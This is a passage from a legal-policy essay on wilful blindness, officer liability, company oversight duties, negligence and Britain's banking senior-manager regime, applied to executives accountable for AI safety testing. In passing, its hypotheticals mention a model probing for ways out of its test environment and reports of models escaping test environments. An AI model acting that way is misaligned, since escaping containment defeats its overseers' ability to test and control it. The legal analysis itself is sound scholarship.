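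The *Jewell* majority replied that this objection assumes an answer to the question in dispute, what "knowingly" means. For decades, courts had read the word to include deliberate ignorance, and Congress had kept using it. That seems a fair reply for old statutes. Legislators writing a new AI law can avoid the problem by defining knowledge as they want.

David Luban, a legal philosopher, argued in *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) that blame depends on why the person stayed ignorant. He contrasted foxes with ostriches. A fox intends to go ahead whatever the truth is, and avoids learning it so that she can deny responsibility. She is at least as bad as someone who knows. An ostrich hides from the truth because she can't face it. Treating her as a knowing wrongdoer ignores the possibility that she would have behaved well if she had learned it.

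The distinction is hard to apply because every defendant will claim to be an ostrich, and a court can only guess what she would have done with a result she never saw. The officer in the invented example avoids the test to protect herself, like a fox, but would have fixed any failure it found, like an ostrich. If courts were lenient with her because she would have fixed the failure, they would be lenient with the person whose ignorance does the most harm. Testing would have prevented the disaster in her case, whereas a fox would have released the model anyway.

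Alexander Sarch, another legal philosopher, takes a position between these in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He thinks wilful ignorance can be as blameworthy as knowledge, but only in some cases, depending on how badly the person failed in a duty to inform herself. On this view, a safety officer whose job is to find out a model's test results would be more blameworthy for not asking about them than a salesman would. An officer who accepts accountability for a risk would be among the easier people to blame.

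One reply is that a jury has no scale for measuring how bad the failure was. Another is that if the executive's real fault is neglecting a duty to look, a legislature could punish that neglect directly instead of pretending that she knew. But that offence might carry a much smaller penalty than knowingly releasing a dangerous model, and the smaller penalty might be too lenient for serious cases of deliberate avoidance.

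People can have good reasons for not knowing something. The law professor Deborah Hellman, whom Kennedy also cited, has defended some lawyers who avoid learning whether their clients are guilty. A safety officer might similarly refuse to read instructions for making a pathogen that a model produced during testing, to limit how many people see them. She can still ask whether the model produced such instructions and how close they came to working, which is all she needs to know to decide whether to release the model.

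The case for blaming chosen ignorance as much as knowledge looks stronger for most of what an AI officer might avoid learning than it was for Jewell. The drugs were in the car whether or not he looked, and a customs officer could still find them by opening the compartment. When a safety officer cancels a test, her colleagues, the regulator and the model's users also lose the result and cannot act on it.

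### Three AI officers

Suppose a law makes it a crime for an officer to knowingly release a model that can break into corporate networks without human help. Three officers at different companies release such models without seeing a test result, and each model later damages a hospital's systems.

Before the first officer's launch, an engineer writes to her that the model got through four of the five stages of a simulated break-in on Tuesday. He expects it to complete the fifth in the full evaluation on Thursday. She cancels the evaluation and replies that she doesn't want that result on file before the launch. This is close to a textbook case of chosen ignorance. An American, Canadian or English court could treat her as knowing that the model had the capability, because the email gave her a specific reason to think it very probably did, she deliberately avoided confirming it, and her reply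 shows her motive.

She would have a better defence if she had written only that there was no time. A Canadian prosecutor would then have to persuade the court that the deadline was a pretext. In the United States, she could say that the same engineer had raised three false alarms that year and that she sincerely thought this was a fourth. If the jurors believed her, they could not find that she knew, however unreasonable her view was. She might still be reckless or negligent, but those are different offences with different penalties.

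The warning also limits what the law can treat her as knowing. If the model had instead helped someone make a pathogen, the engineer's email about break-ins would not show that she suspected it, even if the cancelled evaluation would have revealed it. The owners of the Star Sea benefited from a similar limit, because the Lords looked for a suspicion about the particular defects that mattered.

The second officer requires staff to report risk findings to her in person, never in writing. A colleague tells her in person that the model completed the break-in test. She now has actual knowledge, so a court can find that she knew without relying on the doctrine. Her rule affects only what a prosecutor can prove. Her colleague can testify, and a court may well treat the rule as evidence of what she was trying to do, as the justices treated Sham's silence towards his lawyer.

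Even so, she could escape in practice. Two years later her colleague may remember saying that the model "would probably" get in, while she remembers "might", and the question of a high probability could depend on that one word. Staff may also keep smaller worries to themselves if they have to raise them with the boss in person. The rule has then kept her from suspecting anything, leaving her in much the same position as the third officer.

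The third officer never sets up an evaluation team. Every year she tells the board that the money would do more good in product development. Nobody tests the model for break-ins, so nobody warns her about them. On these facts she did not know about the capability, and she was not wilfully blind to it either, because she never suspected it and so had no suspicion to avoid confirming.

An English judge drew this line in 1935, in a passage quoted in *The Gloria*. A shipowner who had reason to believe that his ship was unseaworthy and deliberately refrained from examining it might count as knowing that it was, but an owner guilty of the "mere omission to take precautions" would not. The third officer has omitted a precaution. She would count as knowing only if there were evidence that she refused the money because someone had told her what the team was likely to find.

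In *Stanford International Bank v. HSBC* (2021), the Court of Appeal applied the same distinction to a large organisation. Robert Allen Stanford had run a Ponzi scheme through his Antiguan bank, which held accounts with HSBC. The liquidators of Stanford's bank accused HSBC of dishonestly assisting the fraud. They could not identify any employee who had suspected it, so they argued that senior management had run HSBC so that "nobody ever got to the point of realising" what was happening. The judges said this was negligence, however serious, and struck out the dishonesty claim before trial. The third officer's lawyers would probably cite this decision first.

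### How specific the suspicion has to be

For wilful blindness, the Court of Appeal followed Lord Scott in requiring a suspicion that is "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts", so an untargeted or speculative suspicion is not enough. Everyone who works on AI suspects that models sometimes fail. If this general suspicion were enough, every officer who skipped a test would count as knowing whatever the test would have found, and wilful blindness would be hard to distinguish from negligence.

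The facts need not be very detailed, though. The judges in *Jewell* agreed that a courier can be guilty without knowing which illegal drug he is carrying. By analogy, an officer would not need to know which software flaw her model would exploit or whose network it would enter, as long as she thought it very likely that the model could break into such networks.

Harder cases fall between "models sometimes fail" and Tuesday's four stages out of five. An officer may have read that several companies' models have escaped from test environments. That resembles the earlier fires in the Star Sea's fleet and would probably not be enough unless something connected the escapes to her own model. Or she may know that her company's previous model passed most of the break-in test and that the new one is better at programming. A jury could reasonably decide either way in that case, and the outcome might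 depend on whether she had told anyone what she expected.

In *R. v. Jorgensen* (1995), a case about a shop that sold obscene videos, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a seller can know what is in a film without watching it, and that deliberately choosing not to know can be enough when he has reason to inquire further. But the prosecution had to show that he knew of, or was wilfully blind to, the particular content that made a film obscene, not just that he knew in general that he sold sex films. An officer who knows in general that she sells powerful models could rely on the same distinction.

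The probability of harm may also be too low to meet either test. The officer in the earlier example thought there was a 20% chance of a serious failure. That is frightening if the failure could shut down hospitals, but it is not a high probability in the ordinary sense, so she would escape the American test even if she had cancelled the evaluation purely to protect herself. The English test instead requires good reason to believe in the fact, and a 20% chance might well fall short of that too. A better standard for catastrophic risks would take account of the size of the harm. Recklessness does this to some extent, because whether a risk is unjustified depends partly on what could go wrong.

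In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A prosecutor would read it to the jury, and might argue that a person who says this in public can't claim to have suspected nothing.

An executive's general public warning about AI would probably not amount to wilful blindness on its own, because it does not identify a model or a dangerous capability. She can sincerely believe both that AI may one day cause a catastrophe and that the model she is releasing this month will not. Even an estimated 25% chance of disaster would be well short of a high probability. If general warnings did count, company lawyers would tell executives to stop giving them, and the public would know less about what the people building the technology think.

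The warnings could still help prove recklessness, for which awareness of a substantial risk may be enough. An officer who had received a specific warning would also find it harder to say that the idea had struck her as absurd. In the HSBC case the Court of Appeal accepted that weaker suspicions are part of a person's state of mind and that a judge can weigh them when deciding whether she was honest.

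### How an officer can avoid being warned

The liquidators in the HSBC case also wanted the court to combine what the bank's different employees knew. Each employee may hold information that looks harmless alone but would reveal a danger if combined with what others know. At an AI company, for example, one engineer might know that a test machine is connected to the internet, and another that the model has been looking for ways out of its test environment. The liquidators warned that refusing to combine employees' knowledge would encourage financial firms to keep information in separate compartments. The judges still refused because, in their view, two people's innocent states of mind cannot be combined into a dishonest one, however large the company is.

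Naming an accountable executive gives both engineers someone to tell, but a court will not assume that they told her. Shipping companies appoint a "designated person ashore", who monitors safety and has direct access to the highest level of management. In March 2025 the container ship Solong sailed at full speed into an anchored tanker off the English coast, killing one of the Solong's crew. The Solong's owners asked the court to cap their liability. The tanker's side could defeat the cap only by proving that the owners themselves had been reckless and had known that such a loss would probably result. It argued that the master's dangerous habits must have been reported to senior management through the normal procedures, and that the designated person's state of mind counted as the company's.

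In *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal* (2026), the High Court judge rejected both arguments. He saw no reason to assume that anyone had reported the habits, and he described the designated person as a link to the decision-makers rather than one of them. The rule on liability caps is exceptionally strict and requires actual knowledge, so the case offers little guidance on turning a blind eye. Still, it suggests that a company could appoint a safety officer and later argue that her knowledge was not the company's.

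The doctrine can also make warnings less welcome. Suppose that in the earlier example the officer's penalty is 20 for ignorance and 200 for knowledge, and that her engineers can give her an early hint about each model. One model in five gets a worrying hint, which means it has a 90% chance of a serious failure. The other four each have a 2.5% chance, so the average is still 20%.

Without the doctrine, she would ignore a worrying hint, because her expected loss would be 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8 if she stayed ignorant and 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 if she ran the test. With the doctrine, a court would treat her as knowing if she avoided the test after such a hint. Her expected loss from staying ignorant would then be 0.9 × 0.1 × 200 = 18, so she would run the test. The doctrine therefore works as intended on the officer with the most reason to worry.

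The doctrine also affects whether she wants the hints at all. If she receives them, her average cost per model is 0.2 × 5.5 for the worrying ones plus 0.8 × 0.05 for the rest, or 1.14. If she arranges never to hear them, it is 0.4. Without the doctrine, her average cost would be 0.4 either way, so she would have no reason to avoid the hints. The wilful blindness doctrine therefore gives her a reason to test once she has a strong suspicion, but also a reason to avoid forming one.

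She can't control this completely, because an engineer can send her a specific written warning without being asked. Once she reads and believes it, she is in the first officer's position. To avoid such warnings, she would have to make her staff reluctant to write them or, like the third officer, employ nobody who knows enough to write them.

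## Duties to find out in criminal and company law

An officer who never sets up an evaluation team has no suspicion that she could have chosen not to confirm, so the doctrine of wilful blindness cannot apply to her. Other rules might apply, because they depend on what she should have found out. Courts and legislatures developed these rules for food, drugs, banks and aircraft, and under most of them she still gains some advantage from not knowing.

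### Bad drugs and rats in the warehouse

Ignorance protects executives least under the American responsible corporate officer doctrine. The doctrine began with the prosecution of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them across state lines under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company over two shipments of misbranded drugs and one of an adulterated drug. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody had proved that he knew of the adulterated drug.

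The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Dotterweich's conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The federal food and drug law did not require prosecutors to prove that he knew of any wrongdoing. The majority accepted that this could be hard on people who had meant no harm, but said Congress had preferred to put the hardship on those who had at least "the opportunity of informing themselves" rather than on a helpless public. The majority refused to define which employees bore this responsibility and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries.

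John Park was further from the violation. He was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 its inspectors found rodents in Baltimore too. When they returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but some of the food was still contaminated. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him, and the court fined him $50 on each of five counts.

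In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that conviction and described the duty behind it. Officers with authority over a danger must seek out and correct violations and, above all, set up measures to prevent them. An officer can argue in her defense that she was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. She must produce some evidence of this, but the prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that she had the power. The justices thought that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean.

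Suppose Congress made it a crime, on the same terms, to release an AI model that can break into corporate networks. An officer who had refused to have the model tested would be as guilty as one who had read the test results. She could hardly claim that she was powerless to stop the release if it needed her signature, but that defense might succeed if the chief executive could overrule her. This would give her a reason to prefer a job with less authority. A legislature that copied the doctrine would therefore have to make sure that the accountable executive had the power to stop a release.

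### Punishing an officer who did not know

Justice Frank Murphy dissented in Dotterweich's case, arguing that guilt is personal. He thought courts should not convict someone for an act he neither took part in nor knew about unless Congress had clearly told them to. His objection was easier to dismiss while penalties were small, as with Park's $250 in fines, but it became more serious when officers started going to prison.

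Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006, tests of the hens and barns found salmonella increasingly often. The company tested its eggs only once before July 2010, when a new federal rule took effect, and that sample was clean. In 2010 about 56,000 Americans fell ill after eating contaminated eggs. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible officers. The government agreed that it had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated, but the judge fined each of them $100,000 and sent them to prison for three months.

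In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences by two votes to one. Judge Murphy wrote that the law punished the DeCosters for their own failure to prevent the violation, not for what their employees did. Judge Gruender agreed with the result because he read Park's case as requiring negligence and thought the DeCosters had been negligent. In dissent, Judge Beam called their conduct "almost wholly nonculpable" and pointed out that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison.

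Gruender's reading answers most of the objection, since an officer who fails to take reasonable care is at fault even if she knows nothing. But the justices in Park's case demanded "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", which sounds stricter than ordinary care. An officer who did everything reasonable might still be guilty if she had the power to do more. The justices reasoned that people who choose to run businesses on which public health depends can expect demanding standards. That seems a fair justification for a fine but a less convincing one for a prison sentence, at least where nobody yet knows how to make the product safe.

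Knowledge still mattered in these cases, even though the prosecution did not have to prove it. Park's claim that he had relied on good subordinates looked much weaker once the jury heard about the 1970 letter, because some of the same people ran sanitation in both cities. The judge who sentenced the DeCosters relied on the positive barn tests, which should have led the DeCosters to test the eggs. Officers who had never tested the barns would have broken the same law but might have received lighter sentences.

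Ignorance can also help an officer avoid prosecution. FDA staff consider what an official knew before they recommend charges, although they may recommend them without proof of knowledge, according to Hogan Lovells' *Re-emergence of FDA Park Doctrine Prosecutions*. In *Executive Order 14294* (2025), the Trump administration told prosecutors of regulatory crimes to focus on people who knew their conduct was unlawful. The order defines these crimes as breaches of federal regulations, whereas Dotterweich and Park broke a statute. Covington's *DOJ White Collar Enforcement Six Months into the Trump Administration* (2025) found it unclear how far prosecutors would keep bringing food and drug cases without proof of intent.

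In the terms of the earlier model, the doctrine sets the penalty for not knowing (U) equal to the penalty for knowing (K) on paper, but prosecutors and judges use their discretion to treat the two differently. Equal penalties must also be large enough to make a test worth paying for. A $250 fine is too small, but the loss of a career might be enough. An article for the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, criticised long bans from the drug industry for three executives who had pleaded guilty to this kind of offence, without proof that they knew of any wrongdoing.

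### What Delaware expects of directors and officers

Company law adds a duty that shareholders can enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations, so a shareholder can sue their directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Any damages go to the company. If an AI model damaged a hospital's systems, the hospital would get nothing from such a suit.

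These suits are known as Caremark claims, after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million following an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In 1996 William Allen, a Delaware judge, approved a settlement with Caremark's directors. He wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that brings it the information it needs. Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach and divided it into two branches. Directors are liable if they made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored warnings, or "red flags", that reached them.

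Either way, the shareholder must prove bad faith, which here means the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Poor judgment is not enough, nor is a reporting system that the directors honestly but wrongly thought was adequate. Allen called this possibly the hardest claim in company law to win, and courts later dismissed most such suits before trial.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received worrying reports about contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and had no procedure requiring managers to pass such reports on. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit against the directors proceed because food safety was the central risk for a company that made only ice cream. The main evidence against the directors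 was their ignorance, which would have protected them if they had been charged with an offence that requires knowledge.

In 2021 another Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors had not discussed it regularly. The judge also thought the shareholders had a good case on the second branch, because the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. The suit settled for $237.5 million. A shareholder could make a comparable argument against an AI company's board that never asked for the results of dangerous-capability evaluations.

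In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a judge held that corporate officers owe the same kind of oversight duty as directors, though usually only for their own area, and that they have to report red flags upwards. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, accusing him of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem. An executive named as accountable for AI risk will find it hard to deny that AI risk is her area.

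Whether an executive gains by not knowing depends on which branch applies. Under the first, she is liable for having no reporting system, so it works like the penalty for a missing test, but almost any genuine system will satisfy it. Under the second, her liability depends on what information reached her. Suppose one officer reads forty incident reports a month, acts on thirty-five and sets five aside. Another receives a one-page summary each quarter that never mentions incidents. If both officers' models later cause a disaster, a shareholder can cite the five reports against the first officer, but the second had a reporting system and received no red flags.

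The bad-faith requirement limits this problem. The first officer should avoid liability if she put the five reports aside for an honest reason, particularly if she wrote it down. The second would risk liability if an email showed that she had asked for a summary with nothing alarming in it. But the first officer would still have to explain her decision, possibly after years of litigation, and the second might never be sued. So a cautious lawyer might well advise an executive to set up a reporting system that sends her less.

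### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A prosecutor may want to convict the company along with the officer or instead of the officer. The English judges in the HSBC case refused to add together what different employees knew. An American court had taken the opposite view in a 1987 case about the Bank of New England.

American banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer of one bank repeatedly withdrew more than that by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The bank denied having the knowledge and intent the crime required. The federal appeals court in Boston approved an instruction that let the jury combine the knowledge of separate employees. It reasoned that companies divide their work into small parts, so a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of what its employees know about those parts.

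Under this approach, an AI company could not avoid liability by separating two engineers who each knew half of a danger, and it would have a reason to combine what they knew. The accountable executive's own position would not change, because the employees' combined knowledge is attributed only to the company.

Other courts have been reluctant to follow. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the idea in a fraud case against SAIC, a government contractor, because it could make a company guilty of deceit when none of its employees had meant to deceive anyone. The Boston ruling is easiest to defend where the law already requires a company to combine information held by different employees, as it did for cash reports. A law that required AI companies to compile reports of safety incidents would put them in a similar position.

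Under American law, as Slabe explains, a company is responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. Prosecutors can therefore build a case on the conduct of almost any employee. English law has been narrower. In 1971 the House of Lords cleared Tesco over a misleading price for washing powder because the person at fault, a shop manager, was too junior to count as the company's "directing mind".

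The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the English rule for economic crimes such as fraud. If a senior manager commits one of these offences while acting within her authority, the company is guilty too. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation. The government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill contained a clause extending this rule to all offences. By August 2026, Slabe was describing the senior-manager test as the general position in England.

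An executive who decides whether AI models are safe to release would probably be a senior manager, so the company would find it harder to argue, as the Solong's owners did about their safety officer, that her state of mind was not its own. But the rule applies only if she has committed the offence. If the offence requires knowledge and she has none, she is not guilty, and neither is the company unless another senior manager knew. The wider rule gives the company its own reason to keep warnings from her, besides any she has to avoid them.

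Another English offence avoids this by making liability depend on what the company did to prevent a crime. Since 2025 a large organisation has been guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures. Because the company has to prove its own precautions, ignorance does not help it. Slabe used this offence as the template for his AI proposal partly because an AI system has no guilty mind for a court to attribute to anyone. He rejects an alternative from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat a company's AI like an employee and infer a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. There might be no such pattern when the first disaster happens.

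### What reasonable testing would have shown

In a negligence suit, a court can judge a developer by what it would have learned from reasonable testing. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gave the example of a company that releases a model without carefully evaluating how criminals could misuse it. Within months, someone uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The paper considered the company plausibly liable under existing American law, although courts had decided very few comparable cases.

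The victim would usually have to show that the misuse was foreseeable, and the industry's own warnings would help. Even an executive's general statement that AI could enable cyberattacks may persuade a jury that her company should have tested for that risk. Courts also treat a failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so each developer that adopts a test makes skipping it riskier for the others.

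In the first lawsuits over chatbots, both sides argue about testing. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into one week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* discusses this and similar cases and defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers.

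Ramakrishnan nevertheless expects liability to discourage developers from investigating their models. A company that tests can cite its diligence in court, but the results may also help a victim prove that the model caused the harm. If they show that the company knew of the danger, a jury can add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. Under negligence law, a company that failed to investigate may therefore have to pay damages, but less than one that knew of the danger. He finds this particularly worrying for AI because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks.

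A developer that skipped a test may also argue that running it would have made no difference. The victim must prove otherwise, for example by showing that the company would have delayed the release if it had seen the result. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that this will often be too hard to prove. But if the company has kept the model, an expert may be able to run the skipped test later. That could show what the officer would have found, but not what she would have done about it.

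Courts can also relax the requirement. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 ruling that when an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. When a model does something that would be a serious crime or similar wrong if a person did it, he would also let the victim's case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. The victim would then depend less on the company's internal records, and the company would gain less by not creating them.

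Weil objects more broadly that current science can't predict or prevent some dangerous behaviour, so a court could not point to a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be careless. He found no case in which an AI developer had answered a claim about its model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. That defence would be unwise in front of a jury because it amounts to admitting that the company released something it did not understand.

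Strict liability would not fully remove the reward for ignorance either, because juries could still award punitive damages against developers that knew of the risk. It also makes evidence of causation more damaging to a developer. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, investigators may never be able to prove that a criminal used it, whereas a company that keeps the model on its own servers can log what users do. Both strict liability and negligence therefore reward publishing the model, which is the riskier form of release, but under negligence a jury can also find that the company was careless to choose it.

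Negligence has a further advantage over strict liability when a disaster could bankrupt the company. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. The more dangerous release is also more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release improves the chance that a jury will find the company careful and award nothing. The company's lawyers can therefore tell its executives, as they could not under strict liability, that good testing might save the business.

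All of this affects the accountable executive mainly through her employer, which would normally pay the damages. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could change that by making officers and directors personally liable for certain catastrophes if the company had not regularly used competent and independent investigators. An officer facing that liability would want an outside evaluation on file even if she would rather not know the result. But the penalty would apply only after a catastrophe, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability reform can fully overcome the incentive not to investigate. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their models' risks before anyone is harmed, and should give independent parties the power to check that they do it properly.

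## What banking's senior-manager regimes require and what they changed

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), British regulators can already penalise a named executive for failing to look into a risk, without proving that she knew about it. Parliament created the regime in response to the Commission that had described the accountability firewall. It has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019. Few industries have as much experience of naming accountable executives as finance, so its record may show whether being named makes executives look harder for problems.

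### From approval to reasonable steps

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime. The PRA supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA supervises how firms behave towards customers and in markets. A bank that wants to appoint a chief executive, a head of finance or another senior manager must satisfy itself that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and then get approval from one or both regulators. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, according to its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). It interviewed about one candidate in twenty and had never formally rejected anyone. But firms withdrew 98 applications that year, some of which would presumably have been refused.

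Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that lists what she answers for. Some items come with the job; the head of operations, for example, answers for the bank's technology. The bank must also divide a list of "prescribed responsibilities" among its senior managers. The list includes outsourcing and the effectiveness of the bank's whistleblowing arrangements. A separate responsibilities map describes how the whole firm is managed. If nobody's statement covers the supplier that runs the bank's payment software, a supervisor comparing the documents should be able to spot the gap before anything goes wrong.

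Supervisors use these documents in their routine work. In letters to banks after important meetings, the PRA increasingly asks which senior manager will deal with each major risk. Sam Woods, its chief executive, said in 2018 that the PRA would ask who was "on the hook" for each of its priorities and what would happen if that person didn't deliver.

The regime also covers people below the senior managers. Banks must certify each year that other staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs, and basic conduct rules apply to nearly all employees. Before hiring someone for a senior or certified post, a bank must ask for references that cover the previous six years and include any misconduct, which makes it harder to escape a bad record by changing employers.

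Under the "duty of responsibility", a regulator can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in the part of the business she was responsible for and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Reasonable steps are those one could reasonably expect from a person in her position. A conduct rule for senior managers sets much the same standard. The regulator can fine her, censure her publicly or ban her from the industry.

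The duty applies only once the firm has broken a rule. The regulator then judges what the manager did about it, and can find her at fault even if she didn't know about the problem. If she ran a sensible test that missed the problem, she should not be held liable, though she would be under strict liability.

### Who has to prove it

In 2013, Parliament legislated to reverse the burden of proof, as the Commission had recommended. If a bank broke a rule, the senior manager responsible would have been guilty of misconduct unless she satisfied the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps. In October 2015, five months before the regime began, the Treasury announced that it would drop the reversal. It was extending the regime to tens of thousands of smaller firms and argued that the reversal would be disproportionate for them. A 2016 Act required the regulator to prove its case, so the reversal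 never took effect.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose a bank's new software fails and nobody can find a record of whether the manager asked about the tests. Under the present rule, the regulator has to prove what she failed to do. With the burden reversed, she would lose because she couldn't show that she had asked. The reversal would therefore have given her a stronger reason to ask questions and keep the answers, but it would also have encouraged her to collect records whether or not they were useful.

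Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, said the change was one of process, not substance. He had a point, because regulators can demand documents and interviews, the statement of responsibilities already establishes who was in charge, and a manager who can't show that she asked any questions will look careless whichever side has the burden of proof.

### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* also created a criminal offence that does depend on what the manager knew. Section 36 applies to a senior manager who takes or agrees to a decision that makes her bank fail, or who doesn't take steps she could have taken to prevent such a decision. She must have been "aware of a risk" at the time that the decision might make the bank fail, and her conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in her job. The maximum penalty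 is seven years in prison and an unlimited fine.

Suppose two chief executives each want to buy a rival bank. One orders a study, reads that the deal has a one-in-ten chance of ruining her bank, and signs anyway. The other cancels the study. The first was plainly aware of the risk, while the second can say that she never saw the figure. That defence helps her less under section 36 than under the American test for wilful blindness, because section 36 requires awareness only of a risk, not of a high probability, and hardly anyone could buy a large bank without realising that it might go badly wrong. Ordering the study also gives the first executive some protection, because it makes it harder for a prosecutor to argue that her conduct fell far below the standard.

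City AM's *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016), an opinion piece published the day the offence took effect, calls it an unworkable "paper tiger". There seem to be no reports of a prosecution in the ten years since. The lack of prosecutions is weak evidence about whether the offence deters anyone, because a prosecution requires a failed bank and Britain has had few. The best-known failure, of Silicon Valley Bank's UK arm in 2023, followed a run on its American parent. Even after a failure that began in Britain, the prosecutor would have to show that a particular decision caused it, and banks often fail after years of bad decisions by many people.

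### The supplier's letter

Regulators have made more use of the reasonable-steps standard. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, essentially for not asking enough questions. TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, had separated from Lloyds in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015 and planned to move the bank to a British version of its own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build, test and run the new platform. Abarca had previously been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company.

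According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), he was formally accountable for TSB's technology, for designing and managing the migration, and for the bank's relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's systems unstable and harm its customers.

TSB moved a few services early, including cash machines and its mobile app, and had problems with each of them. In October 2017 the chief risk officer told the board in a monthly report that TSB still could not understand the risks in the services SABIS was going to provide. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no contracts of its own. Abarca heeded some of these warnings and was instrumental in postponing the migration, which TSB had planned for November 2017. But he did not make sure that the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

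On 4 April 2018 SABIS asked the four suppliers it considered critical to confirm that they were ready. Three answered within a day, and on 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable, though it acknowledged that some tests were unfinished and one supplier had not yet replied. All but one of the confirmations came with caveats about outstanding tasks or tests. SABIS did not pass the suppliers' letters on to TSB at the time. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically, or ask for an updated confirmation before the board's decision on 18 April.

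The day before that decision, Abarca signed a statement for the board that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation "can be relied upon". The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter. The directors received a 972-page memorandum that recommended the move and included signed statements from the senior executives that their departments were ready. The statements were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS.

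TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, and its online, mobile, telephone and branch services began to fail almost immediately. The failures affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve them until December.

The PRA concluded that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. It set his fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, which came to £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million.

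Abarca was at fault under the banking standard because he had relied on a hopeful letter when his job was to question it. The PRA did not find that he had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly, or that he had been dishonest. He would have had a good defence under a law that punished only actual knowledge, because the PRA did not find that he knew the platform would fail. The doctrine of wilful blindness would probably not have applied either, since nothing in the findings suggests that he suspected a disaster and chose not to confirm it.

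Abarca's knowledge still counted against him. The PRA noted that he was aware of the unfinished tests and of doubts about whether TSB could see enough of the risks from SABIS's suppliers. A manager who had heard less might have had less to explain, so there is still some advantage in not being told. But that advantage would have been small for Abarca, because his responsibilities included finding out.

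The fine was also modest, at about a tenth of a year's income, and it came five years after the failure. A manager with nothing else to lose might well prefer such a fine to telling a parent company that was counting on the savings to wait again. The damage to his reputation may be a stronger deterrent. In the earlier model, the fine is a penalty for a harmful outcome (U), not for the missing check itself (A), because the PRA would almost certainly not have fined him over the same letter if the platform had worked.

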